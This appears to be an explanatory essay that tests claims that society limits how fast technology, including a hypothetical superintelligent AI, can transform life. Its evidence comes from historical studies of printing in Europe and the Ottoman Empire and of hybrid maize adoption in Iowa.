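# Can Technology Outrun Society? Social Networks and Predictions of Rapid Transformation

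## The claim, its versions and how to test it

Writers on technology disagree about how quickly and how deeply a capable machine can change a society. Some expect artificial intelligence to remake the world within a few years of matching human ability, because a machine that can do intellectual work can also build better machines. Others think machines change a society only as people buy them, learn to use them, get permission for them and rearrange work around them, all of which happens slowly. Historians, sociologists, economists and AI researchers have each defended part of this second view, usually against a particular forecast. These parts are separate claims that need separate evidence.

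### The prediction of a singularity

The main forecast at issue is the technological singularity, a predicted period in which self-improving machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to foresee or steer. Its central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought such a machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, and that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

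The mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave later dates for it. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He expected the "Post-Human era" to begin a month or two after that intelligence arrived, or perhaps a day or two.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period of technical change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it to affect every institution. In his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade. He estimated that the whole twentieth century's progress would have taken only about twenty years at the rate reached in 2000. The same amount of progress would then take fourteen years, and the next such amount only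 seven. The twenty-first century as a whole would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reports that he dates the Singularity to around 2045.

Vinge, one of the prediction's founders, thought superhuman intelligence was essential. Without it, he wrote in an aside, the world would get a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed". On a natural reading, he agreed with the prediction's critics that society limits what ordinary technology can do, and the disagreement is over whether machine intelligence is an exception.

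### What "network" means

In this discussion, "social network" has its sociological meaning of people and organisations together with the ties between them, such as kinship, trade and authority. One can draw such a network, count the ties and see which members the rest depend on. In a broader sense, the term also includes the institutions and shared culture that those ties carry, such as property law, money, schooling and habits of work. Writers who describe civilisation as a web that technology cannot escape usually mean this broader sense.

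A medieval example shows both senses of "network". Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, takes it from the historian Lynn White. Peasants who moved north from the Italian peninsula left dry, sandy soil for wet river valleys, where they adopted a heavy wheeled plough. It needed eight oxen, while the old scratch-plough had needed two. Few peasants owned eight, so households pooled their animals, combined their land into large open fields and let a village council coordinate the planting. The pooling of oxen between households is a network in the narrow sence, while the council's authority and the customs of the open field belong to the broad sense. A plough's technological capacity is what it can do when it works as designed, whether or not anyone uses it. That capacity was the same for a lone household as for a village, but only the village had enough oxen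 to use it.

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) stretches the broad sense further. It describes society as a "complex, highly connected, network of agents", and counts as an agent any entity with some degree of autonomy, intentionality and identity, including self-driving cars and corporations. It adds that the interactions among agents shape society far more than the characteristics of any one agent do. But defining agents this broadly settles in advance whether a machine could escape the network, because a thinking machine would always be a member of it, whatever it did to the people in it. For the question to have any content, the human social network has to mean people, their organisations and the ties between them.

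### Three claims

The idea that technology cannot outrun society contains three claims:

- The pace claim: society, not technical capacity, sets the speed at which a technology changes how people live.
- The direction claim: technology strengthens trends and inequalities that already exist and does not start new ones.
- The ceiling claim: no technology, however capable, can replace or escape the human social network.

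The pace claim has the most defenders. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply it to present-day AI in "AI as Normal Technology". Economists explain it with the weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the output of the whole chain. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives a medical example in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). A "lab on a chip" takes many more measurements from a single drop of blood than older methods could. Nordmann points out that doctors already have more physiological information than they can put to good use, and that the extra data would be of little use without great advances in systems biology, pathology and physiology.

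The example is a good one, but part of the bottleneck is missing science rather than a slow society. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, can reply that a superhuman machine would supply the missing biological knowledge. To counter that reply, a defender of the pace claim has to point to delays that more intelligence would not remove, such as the time it takes to run a clinical trial or retrain hospital staff.

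Nordmann also denies that technical progress is speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent over those years. Nordmann, who was about 52 when he wrote, thought he had seen much less change. This is thin evidence, because it relies on one family's memory and compares eighty years with fifty. It is also in tension with the pace claim, since his grandmother's world changed enormously within a single life.

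Sharov and Gordon (2013) attempt something closer to measurement in *Life Before Earth*. They are biologists writing mainly about the age of life, and they discuss the singularity only near the end. They note that computer chips and DNA sequencing have doubled in performance about once a year, while scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and patents double roughly every 25. They conclude that the "functional complexity" of civilisation as a whole doubles about once a generation, some twenty times more slowly than its fastest technologies. Their explanation is that economies direct money to whatever is limiting growth at the time. Once computing is cheap and plentiful, something else becomes the constraint, and faster computers matter less. This explanation is plausible, but the numbers are weaker, because publications and patents are counts of documents, which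 can double whether a society changes a great deal or hardly at all.

The direction claim appears most clearly in Kentaro Toyama's thesis of amplification, that technology magnifies the abilities and intentions of existing people and institutions. The ceiling claim is the boldest of the three. François Chollet's argument against the intelligence explosion, that a mind's power depends on the civilisation around it, gives it some support. Sharov and Gordon assert it outright, arguing that technology cannot compete with humans because humans control the resources and would not let machines take over. They offer little evidence for this prediction about what people will do.

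Each claim can hold while the other two fail. If a technology takes a century to spread because every user must retrain, but it ruins the old ruling class along the way and eventually runs the economy without people, only the pace claim holds. If machines spread as fast as factories can make them and carry the existing trend towards automation to the point where production needs no human partners, only the direction claim holds. Vinge's forecast is close to this second case, since he expected automation to take "higher and higher level jobs" and saw this already happening in 1993. If everyone owns a new device within two years and it drives an established elite from power, but people still hold the property and give the orders, only the ceiling claim holds.

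The pace claim can hold in the long run only if some version of the ceiling claim is also true. If machines replaced the human network, society would no longer set the pace.

Separating the three claims matters because each has different implications for the singularity. If the pace claim is true, the predicted timetable is wrong, but a transformation as complete as any Kurzweil describes could still happen slowly. The direction claim alone doesn't imply any delay. The ceiling claim is compatible with several decades' worth of upheaval in three or four years, as long as people are still in charge afterwards.

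### Determinism, lag, shaping and momentum

Scholars were arguing about technological determinism well before computers. This is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist, though readers of Marx dispute whether he was a determinist. A softer version of the view holds that technology is the main driver of social change, but that social conditions affect whether people adopt a device and how they use it.

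Hughes, a historian of technology and a critic of determinism, thinks the hard version survives mostly in popular talk, such as forecasts since the Second World War that atomic, computer and information revolutions would each bring dramatic social change. He treats White as the determinist worth reading. White traced feudalism to the stirrup, which he argued changed mounted warfare so much that a new warrior aristocracy arose, with land to support its specialised way of fighting. If White is right, a small piece of equipment started a new social order, and the direction claim has at least one serious counterexample. But the chain from stirrup to landed aristocracy is long, and each link needs its own evidence. Feudalism was also a network of people at every level, so White's account would not refute the ceiling claim even if it were entirely correct.

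In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn published a theory that also treats technology as the usual source of change. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a summary of his theory, explains that an invention combines existing elements, so the number of possible inventions grows with the stock of past ones, and the stock tends to grow exponentially. This idea preceded Kurzweil's curve by about eighty years. Law, custom and social organisation adjust to inventions only after a delay, which Ogburn called cultural lag. *Social Change*, a review of his book, gives the example of the move from farming to industry, which disrupted family life until societies developed compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws.

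Ogburn gives mostly mundane reasons for the delay. Most American state legislatures of his day met only every two years, often for short sessions. Laws to compensate injured workers had to pass through legislatures that also represented the many people who ran no risk of injury. People come to see old ways of doing things as morally right, and one custom is often tied to another that has no reason to change. Ogburn was also clear that change begins with technology. Nobody adopted steam power in order to alter the family, he argued, but it took production out of the home, made cities grow and changed the position of women.

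Cultural lag differs from the pace claim. In Ogburn's account, people take up the machine readily and the rules adjust later, whereas under the pace claim people leave the machine idle, or use it badly, until rules and organisations change. Ogburn also thought most modern social changes start with material inventions, which counts against the direction claim. His theory had a weakness that affects every later argument of the kind, because somebody has to decide which adjustment was due before anyone can measure how late it is. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the idea of lag as subjective, and that the idea let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

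In the 1980s a group of scholars argued against determinism with a thesis called the social shaping of technology, the name Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman gave to their 1985 collection. It holds that designers, buyers and regulators face real choices about what to build, and that different choices favour different groups. On this view, any invention can develop in more than one way. Hughes's favourite evidence for this is Louis Hunter's 1949 study of American steamboats, which differed in technical detail between the eastern waters and the Mississippi. But Hunter explained the differences by geography, so his study is evidence against a single best design without showing that society made the choice. Electrification in Victorian England is a better case. Small-town councils there were apprehensive about the new technology and, by Hughes's account in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology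 We Deserve*, stopped it for many years, even though it worked.

Under Hughes's own theory, technological momentum, each of the two schools is right at a different time. He used the term in a 1969 article on hydrogenation, an industrial chemical process, in Germany, and returned to it in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarizes that book's view that a technology's course depends on both social pulls and constraints and what is scientifically and technically possible. Hughes studied large systems, which *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, describes as complex networks of people and devices. While such a system is young, society can steer it or block it, as the English councils did. As it matures, it gathers investors, trained staff, suppliers and laws, and it becomes hard to redirect. By then it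 is shaping the society around it. For example, the cities of the American West Coast, which grew up with the car, have a different layout from the older cities of the East.

Whether society controls a technology or has to adapt to it therefore depends on the date. An observer of electric power in its first decade would have seen society in control, while an observer fifty years later would have seen a system that whole towns had to adapt to. Some of the resistance to new technology also comes from the momentum of old technology. The "society" that the pace claim describes as slow consists partly of roads, wires, factories and the people whose livelihoods depend on them.

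### Questions to put to a case

Three questions help to tell the claims apart in a historical case.

1. Was the change under way before the technology arrived?
2. Did the same technology produce different results in different societies?
3. Did the structure of ties or power change, or only the speed of what passed through it?

Answering the first question, about direction, requires a record from before the technology of whatever is supposed to have changed, such as wages, literacy or city size. If the trend was already rising and then rose more steeply, the technology accelerated it. If the trend was flat or falling and then turned, that is evidence against the direction claim. A general impression that "things were moving that way" is not enough, because people can find a forerunner for nearly anything in hindsight.

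The second question separates determinism from its rivals. If one device led to similar results in very different societies, the device probably caused most of the change; if results diverged, something local mattered. This comparison is also the best evidence on pace, provided one knows when the technology worked in each society and when it had changed most people's lives there. If the interval is ten years in one country and eighty in another, technical capacity cannot explain the difference. The comparison can mislead, as with the steamboat, where the device may not have been the same in each place and the rivers may have caused the difference in results.

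The third question is how deep the change goes. If two merchants who used to write to each other begin to telephone, their messages travel faster but the tie between them stays the same. If the telephone instead lets each of them deal directly with customers whom a middleman used to control, the middleman loses his position and the structure changes. Hughes takes a larger example from the business historian Alfred Chandler. After 1882, the managers of the Standard Oil Trust controlled a loose federation of 40 companies through exchanges of stock and other financial devices. They combined new refining methods with better transport and communications to keep oil moving from well to customer, and later concentrated about a quarter of the world's kerosene production in three refineries. Kerosene became much cheaper, but control over the industry also moved. Such a change can still fit the direction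 claim if it enlarged a power that someone already held, so the first and third questions have to be asked together.

A test of the ceiling claim needs to guard against two ways of saving it after the fact. Almost every change has some precedent, so a defender can wait for the outcome and then describe it as something society was already doing, with a little help from machines. Doing this every time makes the claim unfalsifiable. A defender can also widen the definition of the network to include whatever displaced people. Those who predict rapid transformation can likewise say that it is already under way. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", which allows a believer to count any new gadget as confirmation.

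A prediction is easier to test if the forecaster says beforehand what would count as failure. Sharov and Gordon make the safety of humans conditional on machines not becoming fully self-reproducing, and they base it on human control of resources. Machines that built their own successors without human suppliers, or that held wealth and power no person could take back, would therefore count against their argument. Vinge also named a sign that no singularity was coming. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

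Historical evidence is only a weak test of the ceiling claim, even when the conditions are fixed in advance. Ploughs, steamboats and power stations could not have replaced the people who used them, so the human network's survival through those technologies is poor evidence about what would happen with a machine that might replace its users.

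## Printing in Europe and the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had worked in about 200 European cities, and Jewish printers had brought the press to Constantinople, the Ottoman capital. But the Ottoman government did not approve printing in Arabic script, the script then used for Turkish, until the 1720s.

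### Cities with early presses

Historians often count printing among the great revolutions, but economists who looked for its effects on national income and productivity found almost none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked instead at cities, where most buyers of print lived. Deaths exceeded births in the cities of this period, so they grew mainly by attracting migrants, and a growing population was a rough sign of prosperity. Dittmar combined records of which cities had a press by 1500 with estimates of their populations from 1300 to 1800.

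Cities with an early press grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than cities without one, after accounting for differences in size, location, universities, political status and the security of property. Two findings count against the possibility that printers chose towns that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar found that the same cities had no significant growth advantage between 1400 and 1500, and sea ports, many of which were about to do well, were less likely than other cities to get an early press.

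His main answer to the worry uses distance from Mainz. Printers cast their type from a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and at first only a few men in Mainz knew the recipe. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to dismantle a press before the heirs could get it. The earliest known published instructions date from 1540. Until then, the recipe spread as printers moved to new towns, and most of them had trained under Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. A town near Mainz therefore had a better chance of getting an early press, regardless of its own prospects.

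Dittmar used distance to predict which cities would have a press, then tested whether cities with a higher predicted chance grew faster. Economists call a variable used this way an "instrument." If distance affects growth only through printing, the method approximates a comparison in which cities received presses at random. He estimated that an early press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century.

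The 78-point figure is less reliable than the 20-point one because its margin of error reaches almost to zero. Dittmar reports no significant link between distance from Mainz and growth before printing, but his estimate for 1400–1500 has the same sign as the one for 1500–1600 and is slightly larger. It falls short of statistical significance only because it is less precise. He also found no significant result when he replaced distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. This supports the claim that printing spread from Mainz more than it supports the claim that being near Mainz had no other advantages.

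He explains the growth mostly by commerce. From 1478, presses produced arithmetic textbooks that taught young merchants to work out interest, profit shares and exchange rates, and guides to double-entry bookkeeping followed. Print was cheap mainly where it was produced, because transport was expensive. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

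Ports gained most from early presses, since better bookkeeping is more useful where there is sea trade. In cities without a port, an early press made little measurable difference. Only sixteen of the 202 cities with population figures for every century were ports with early presses, so this part of the result is fragile.

Printing was a new trade outside the existing guild rules, and governments and the Church largely left the first printers alone. Even so, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had no press in 1500. For anyone who could not make type, a set of equipment cost between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages, so a printer usually needed a financial backer as well as knowledge of the secret printing process.

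### Presses and the Reformation

In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, began publicly attacking the Roman Church, starting with its indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sin. Printers in several cities soon reproduced his arguments. Over the next three years his writings sold more than 300,000 copies.

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, used distance from Mainz to test whether the press helped the Reformation. He found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In the 2012 version of the paper, he estimated the gap at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. He argues that it narrowed because an early press helped the Reformation take hold, while politics and the wider spread of printing mattered more to whether it lasted.

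The method is less convincing here than in Dittmar's study because Mainz lies in the German-speaking lands, where the Reformation began and people could read Luther's German pamphlets. A town near Mainz may have turned Protestant for reasons that had little to do with its press. Rubin controls for a range of other influences, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Some historians reject the idea that the press caused the Reformation. Rubin quotes Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose 1958 history of the book called that thesis "ridiculous". The Church didn't expect the press to harm it. The Church was one of the early printers' biggest customers, and ordered indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

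### Luther's personal ties

Luther's complaints were also much older than the press. Peter Waldo in the twelfth century, John Wyclif in the fourteenth and Jan Hus in the early fifteenth had raised similar ones, and the authorities crushed their movements or confined them to isolated sects. In *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (2020), Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, including Rubin, asked whether Luther succeeded partly through people he knew.

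The researchers reconstructed Luther's contacts from the letters he sent, the towns he visited and the home towns of students who enrolled at Wittenberg from 1517. They left out Wittenberg and Erfurt, where he had lived. They stopped at the end of 1522 because the first towns formally adopted the Reformation in 1523, and later contact might have been a result of a town's conversion. They compared 300 cities of the Holy Roman Empire, the federation of territories that covered much of Central Europe. Their adjusted figures account for whether a city had a press and whether it printed Luther's works, as well as its size, its distance from Wittenberg and the presence of a university or a bishop.

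| Contact with Luther by the end of 1522 | Protestant by 1530, with this contact | Protestant by 1530, without it | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from Luther | 46% | 17% | 13.6 points |
| Visit by Luther | 50% | 16% | 18.6 points |
| Students at Wittenberg | 38% | 7% | 9.7 points |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 12.4 points |

More than half of the 30-point gap in the bottom row disappears after adjustment, so towns in touch with Luther were already more likely to convert for other reasons. Other such reasons may explain some of the remaining gap, because Luther didn't choose his correspondents at random. Students who enrolled at Wittenberg before 1517 had no effect on whether their home towns converted, which suggests that a connection with Wittenberg mattered only once students had the Reformation's ideas to take home. But towns that already sympathised with Luther may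 also have been keener to send him students.

The neighbouring towns of Konstanz and Überlingen, in the far south-west of Germany, show how personal ties to Luther could help the Reformation spread. They were similar in size and lay eight miles apart across a lake, and neither had a printing press in 1500. People in Konstanz had exchanged letters with Luther, and five students from the town went to Wittenberg after 1517. One of them, Thomas Blarer, helped to burn the papal document that excommunicated Luther, then went home, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the city council in 1525. Konstanz adopted the Reformation two years later and drove out its bishop. Überlingen had no letters from Luther and no students with him, and it stayed Catholic. Luther's printed works had reached the town, where people publicly burned them in 1521, but it had no local group ready to act on them.

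Becker and colleagues also simulated the spread of the Reformation through 328 cities, 68 of which were Protestant by 1530. In one version, it spread only along trade routes, and each city had a threshold of two, meaning that it converted once two of its trading neighbours had. The Reformation never spread beyond the seven towns around Wittenberg where the simulation started. When it spread only through Luther's contacts, he had to convert 56 percent of the towns he was in touch with to match the real total, but only 36 percent of them actually converted. When it could spread through both trade and Luther's contacts, converting about 32 percent was enough.

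The simulations make a combination of personal ties and trade a plausible explanation. They are weaker evidence than the regressions, because the researchers tried a range of success rates and could expect one to match. None of the three versions includes print, so they cannot show how much pamphlets added.

Political ties also affected the spread of Protestantism. In *Adopting a New Religion*, Cantoni (2011) studied the territories of the Holy Roman Empire, whose lords took a legal and military risk by breaking with Rome. He found that territories closer to Wittenberg were more likely to adopt Protestantism, which fits his theory that lords felt safer adopting it once powerful neighbours had done so.

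Social ties could also slow the Reformation, depending on whom they connected a town to. Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht all had connections to Luther, but they lay under Habsburg rule and close to Catholic universities, and officials there censored Lutheran books and arrested preachers. Becker, Pfaff and colleagues (2023), in *Competing social influence in contested diffusion*, later mapped the contacts of Erasmus, the Dutch scholar who opposed Luther, and found that these contacts were associated with a weaker Reformation.

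### Why Ottoman approval took so long

Printing had been under way in Constantinople for more than two centuries before the sultan approved a press for Turkish, the language of his government. Khabar Keslan's *Pluralism's Imprint* credits two Jewish brothers, David and Samuel Nahmias, with the city's first press, and notes that the empire's minorities had been printing since the late 1400s. The official İbrahim Müteferrika opened the first approved press for Turkish in Arabic characters in 1727, according to Daktilo1984's *Osmanlı'da Bir Meşruluk Kaynağı Olarak Ulema*, an essay on religious scholars as a source of legitimacy.

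Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*, attribute the Ottoman delay in adopting printing to the sultan's reliance on religious authorities. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply from people who accept his right to rule, and Ottoman religious authorities helped persuade people to accept it. Printing would have weakened those authorities' standing and so could have reduced the sultan's revenue, even if no printed book criticised him. This gave him a reason to restrict printing.

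In Europe, the same arrangement between rulers and clergy had broken down more than a century before Gutenberg. Kings had little reason to stop printers, and the Church could not have stopped them alone, especially since printers could move between many rival states. On this account, the sultans approved printing in Arabic script in the eighteenth century because by then they had found other sources of legitimacy.

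The same economists turned this into a general model in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011). A ruler may refuse a technology that would make his country richer if it harms someone who gives him legitimacy. He accepts it when he gains another source of legitimacy that the technology does not threaten.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* points out that the Ottomans were quick to adopt advances in military technology. The theory explains this better than the idea that Ottoman society was simply hostile to new things, because better guns strengthened the sultan without weakening religious scholars.

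The theory's timing is harder to defend. The Church in Europe bought printed work eagerly for some sixty years before Luther, so a sultan in 1490 may not have foreseen the danger. After the 1520s, a later sultan could have learned of it from Europe's example. To explain the change of policy, the theory also needs evidence, independent of the approval of the press, that new sources of legitimacy had appeared by the 1720s. Without that evidence, the theory could explain approval at any date.

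The historian Kathryn Schwartz has argued that there is little evidence for the popular claim that Ottoman sultans formally banned printing. A government can leave a trade unapproved for centuries without forbidding it. If there was no ban, the delay in adopting printing must have had other causes.

One likely cause was the copyists who made their living writing out manuscripts. Khabar Keslan reports that the approval of the press alarmed them, and that Sultan Ahmet III's decree limited presses to secular works. Copyists kept the work of reproducing the Quran, the hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and similar texts. Most of the books European printers produced before 1500 were religious, so the decree barred Ottoman presses from what had been the European trade's main market.

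Part of the delay was technical, because Arabic script is harder to print than Latin script. Its letters join and change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type.

Low demand may have mattered as well, though cause and effect are hard to separate. A country with few readers cannot support many printers, but people are also less likely to learn to read where books are scarce and expensive. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* reports that the empire had far fewer presses than the rest of Europe in 1700, and describes the press as necessary but not sufficient for mass literacy.

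Events after 1727 suggest that official refusal does not explain the whole delay. According to *Regulating the Literary Space*, a study of late Ottoman printing, the press was still confined to the bureaucracy at the beginning of the nineteenth century. The loss of the religious market may explain some of the slow growth after 1727.

### Did the press act alone?

Historians of the book disagree about how much change the press caused by itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein's two-volume study of 1979 presented it as "an agent of change". First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* notes that many studies of print and Protestantism have followed hers. Eisenstein argued that print gave scholars new ways to compare and combine ideas. She also thought printers' workshops brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together in a commercial setting for the first time.

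In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns argued instead that printers, booksellers and readers had to build print's authority through their own rules and reputations, because a press does not make a page trustworthy. Rubin cites Johns's argument that the culture of handwritten books survived for well over a century after the press arrived. In a memoir that Dittmar quotes, Thomas Platter, who was born in 1499 and later became a printer, remembered a school where nine teachers lectured at once in the same room and nobody had a printed book. The pupils wrote down what they heard and carried home thick volumes of notes.

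Research also suggests that the press's effects depended on how people organised the printing trade. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a reposted research column, covers more than 190 towns in central Europe. Towns with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation later produced more Protestant material, even after accounting for how much each town had printed before. One plausible reason is that authorities could pressure a single printer more easily than several competitors. A project report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, likewise concludes that competition among printers strongly shaped the press's effect on Europe's economy.

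The Ottoman case supports Johns's view, since presses ran in Constantinople for more than two hundred years without creating a large Turkish reading public. Eisenstein's view better explains why religious authorities and copyists had reason to fear the press. The evidence fits the view that the press had large effects, but only where people had reasons to use it and were free to sell what it printed.

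### Pace, direction and ceiling

The comparison between Europe and the Ottoman Empire is the best support for the claim that society sets the pace of technological change. Printing spread through Europe in about fifty years, but the Ottoman authorities took nearly three hundred to officially approve it for Turkish. The difficulty of printing in Arabic type may explain part of that difference, but most of it came from politics, religion and the book trade.

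Change can be fast even when society sets the pace. In Becker and colleagues' sample, 19 percent of cities were Protestant within thirteen years of Luther's first attack on the Church. These cities had old grievances, and many had residents with ties to Wittenberg. Some of Europe's own delay was also technical, because nobody could cast good type without the recipe.

The evidence is mixed on whether printing reinforced existing patterns or started new ones. Ports already had an advantage in trade, and printing increased it. The Ottoman decree also protected an existing order by reserving religious books for copyists. But the European cities that adopted printing early had not clearly been growing faster than others beforehand, which suggests that the press started something new in at least some of them.

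The Reformation is stronger evidence against the direction claim. It took whole cities away from the Roman Church, shifting power from an institution that had been among the printers' best customers. One could argue that print merely strengthened demands for reform that were already centuries old, but the earlier movements had failed.

The printing press, like the plough and the steamboat, could not replace the people who used it, so it provides little evidence about the ceiling claim. Luther's pamphlets travelled hundreds of miles without him, but the reformers in Konstanz still needed a returning student to join them and stand for the council.

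## Hybrid maize and how farmers took it up

Most Iowa farmers did not plant hybrid maize, which Americans call hybrid corn, until the late 1930s, although no ruler or church was stopping them. The first commercial seed had gone on sale in 1925, and it usually gave a bigger harvest than the old varieties. The US Secretary of Agriculture from 1933 had founded a company to sell hybrid seed.

### Two communities in Iowa

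Before hybrids, a farmer chose good ears from his own harvest and planted their kernels the next spring. The wind carried pollen between plants, so nobody controlled both parents. Sutch (2008) describes how that changed in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. In 1908 two scientists published results showing that a cross between two inbred lines grew better than ordinary maize, but the inbred parents produced so little seed that the cross was too expensive to sell. Donald Jones solved this problem in 1918 by crossing two such crosses with each other. But kernels saved from a hybrid crop yield much less the next year, so the farmer has to buy new seed every spring.

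In the early 1940s Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, set out to learn how the seed had spread. He assigned his assistant Neal Gross to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross date the end of the experimental stage to about 1927 and report that practically every Iowa farmer was using hybrids a little over ten years later. They thought this extremely fast compared with the spread of other practices that scientists recommended. But some farmers had used the seed for ten years or more before others tried it.

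Unawareness of hybrid seed explains little of the delay in adopting it. An Iowa pamphlet, *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, puts the average time between hearing of the seed and adopting it at seven years. Farmers usually heard of it first from salesmen, but were persuaded mostly by their neighbours' experience. A farmer could look at a neighbour's hybrid crop and ask what it had cost. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003), a review of this research for the public advisers who teach American farmers new methods, quotes Ryan and Gross's remark that each farmer's acceptance "offers new stimulus to the remaining ones".

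The interviews cannot show exactly how much the neighbours mattered. Some farmers were recalling decisions they had made more than ten years earlier. Neighbours also share soil, weather and salesmen, so two of them might change their seed in the same year without either influencing the other.

Farmers had reasons to hesitate over hybrid maize. Many took pride in picking good seed, a skill that hybrids made useless. Farmers who switched also had to buy seed from the salesman every year because they could no longer grow their own.

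### The S-shaped curve

Ryan and Gross counted how many farmers adopted the seed in each year and got a bell curve, with a few early, a few late and most in the middle. Adding up the same numbers year by year gives an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The usual formula for it is the logistic:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share of farmers or land using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share it finally reaches. The slope, b, controls how fast use rises, and the constant a shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth equals b × P × (1 − P/K). It is slow at first because few people use the technology, and slow at the end because few are left to adopt it. It is fastest when use reaches half the ceiling.

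Sutch reports that hybrids covered 0.7 percent of Iowa's maize land in 1933 and 99.5 percent in 1943. As a rough example, the logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a slope of about 1.02 a year. It passes 10 percent late in 1935 and 50 percent late in 1937, and it takes a little over four years to climb from 10 to 90 percent. Sutch's figures show Iowa passing 10 percent in 1936, so the curve fits well there. But it predicts a rise of about 17 percentage points between 1936 and 1937. The actual rise, with a severe drought in between, was 21.2 points.

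The shape of the curve does not show what caused it. If each user has some chance of persuading each non-user he meets, adoption follows a logistic curve, as in a simple epidemic. But adoption could follow almost the same curve if farmers never spoke to each other. Suppose the seed gets steadily better or cheaper, and each farmer switches once it is profitable on his own land. If a few farms are very suitable, a few very unsuitable and most in between, adoption again follows an S-shaped curve.

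### Profit and persuasion

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, gave the economist's explanation. He fitted logistic curves to data for American states and farming districts, and used them to compare when adoption began, how fast it rose and the level at which it stopped. He counted adoption as beginning in the year hybrids covered 10 percent of a district's maize land.

Griliches attributed late starts mainly to the supply of seed. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in a different climate or soil, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit. He attributed the speed of adoption and its final level at least partly to how much farmers gained from switching. The remaining delay came from the time farmers needed to see that conditions had changed.

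Much of this is compatible with what Ryan and Gross found. They compared farmers within two communities, where everyone could buy the same seed, whereas Griliches compared regions, where the available seed and the gains from it differed. Differences in profit can explain why Iowa reached 10 percent in 1936 and Ohio, Nebraska and Missouri only in 1939, while the influence of neighbours can explain why one Iowa farmer switched before another. Farmers also learn partly from their neighbours what is profitable. The two accounts conflict only if farmers turned down seed they knew would be profitable, or bought unprofitable seed because others had bought it.

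Sutch argues that some early buyers did the second. He says that Griliches, using sources from 1940 and later, assumed hybrids had yielded 15 to 20 percent more grain from the beginning. Sutch looked at trials from 1926 to 1933 in which Iowa farmers planted hybrids and older varieties in adjacent fields. The hybrids' average advantage was only 9.3 percent, or less than four extra bushels an acre for a typical farmer and perhaps six for a very good one.

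Hybrid seed cost $6 a bushel during the Depression, and a bushel was enough to plant two acres, so the seed cost about $3 an acre. When maize sold for 32 cents a bushel, as it did in 1931 and 1932, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to recover that cost. At 80 cents, a price of the late 1920s, he would have needed fewer than four. Sutch's case is therefore strong for the worst years of the Depression but weaker for any year when maize sold for more.

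If he is right, the seed was improving while farmers hesitated. Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest seed company, later planted 41 of its varieties from 1934 to 1989 side by side, and yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each year of breeding. A farmer who held out until 1938 bought better seed than he had refused in 1930. Looking back on his work, Griliches also named rising relative yields and a falling price as major driving forces. Hybrids reached their full potential only with nitrogen fertiliser and dense planting. Dense planting meant replacing the horse, which needed a wide path between the rows, with a tractor.

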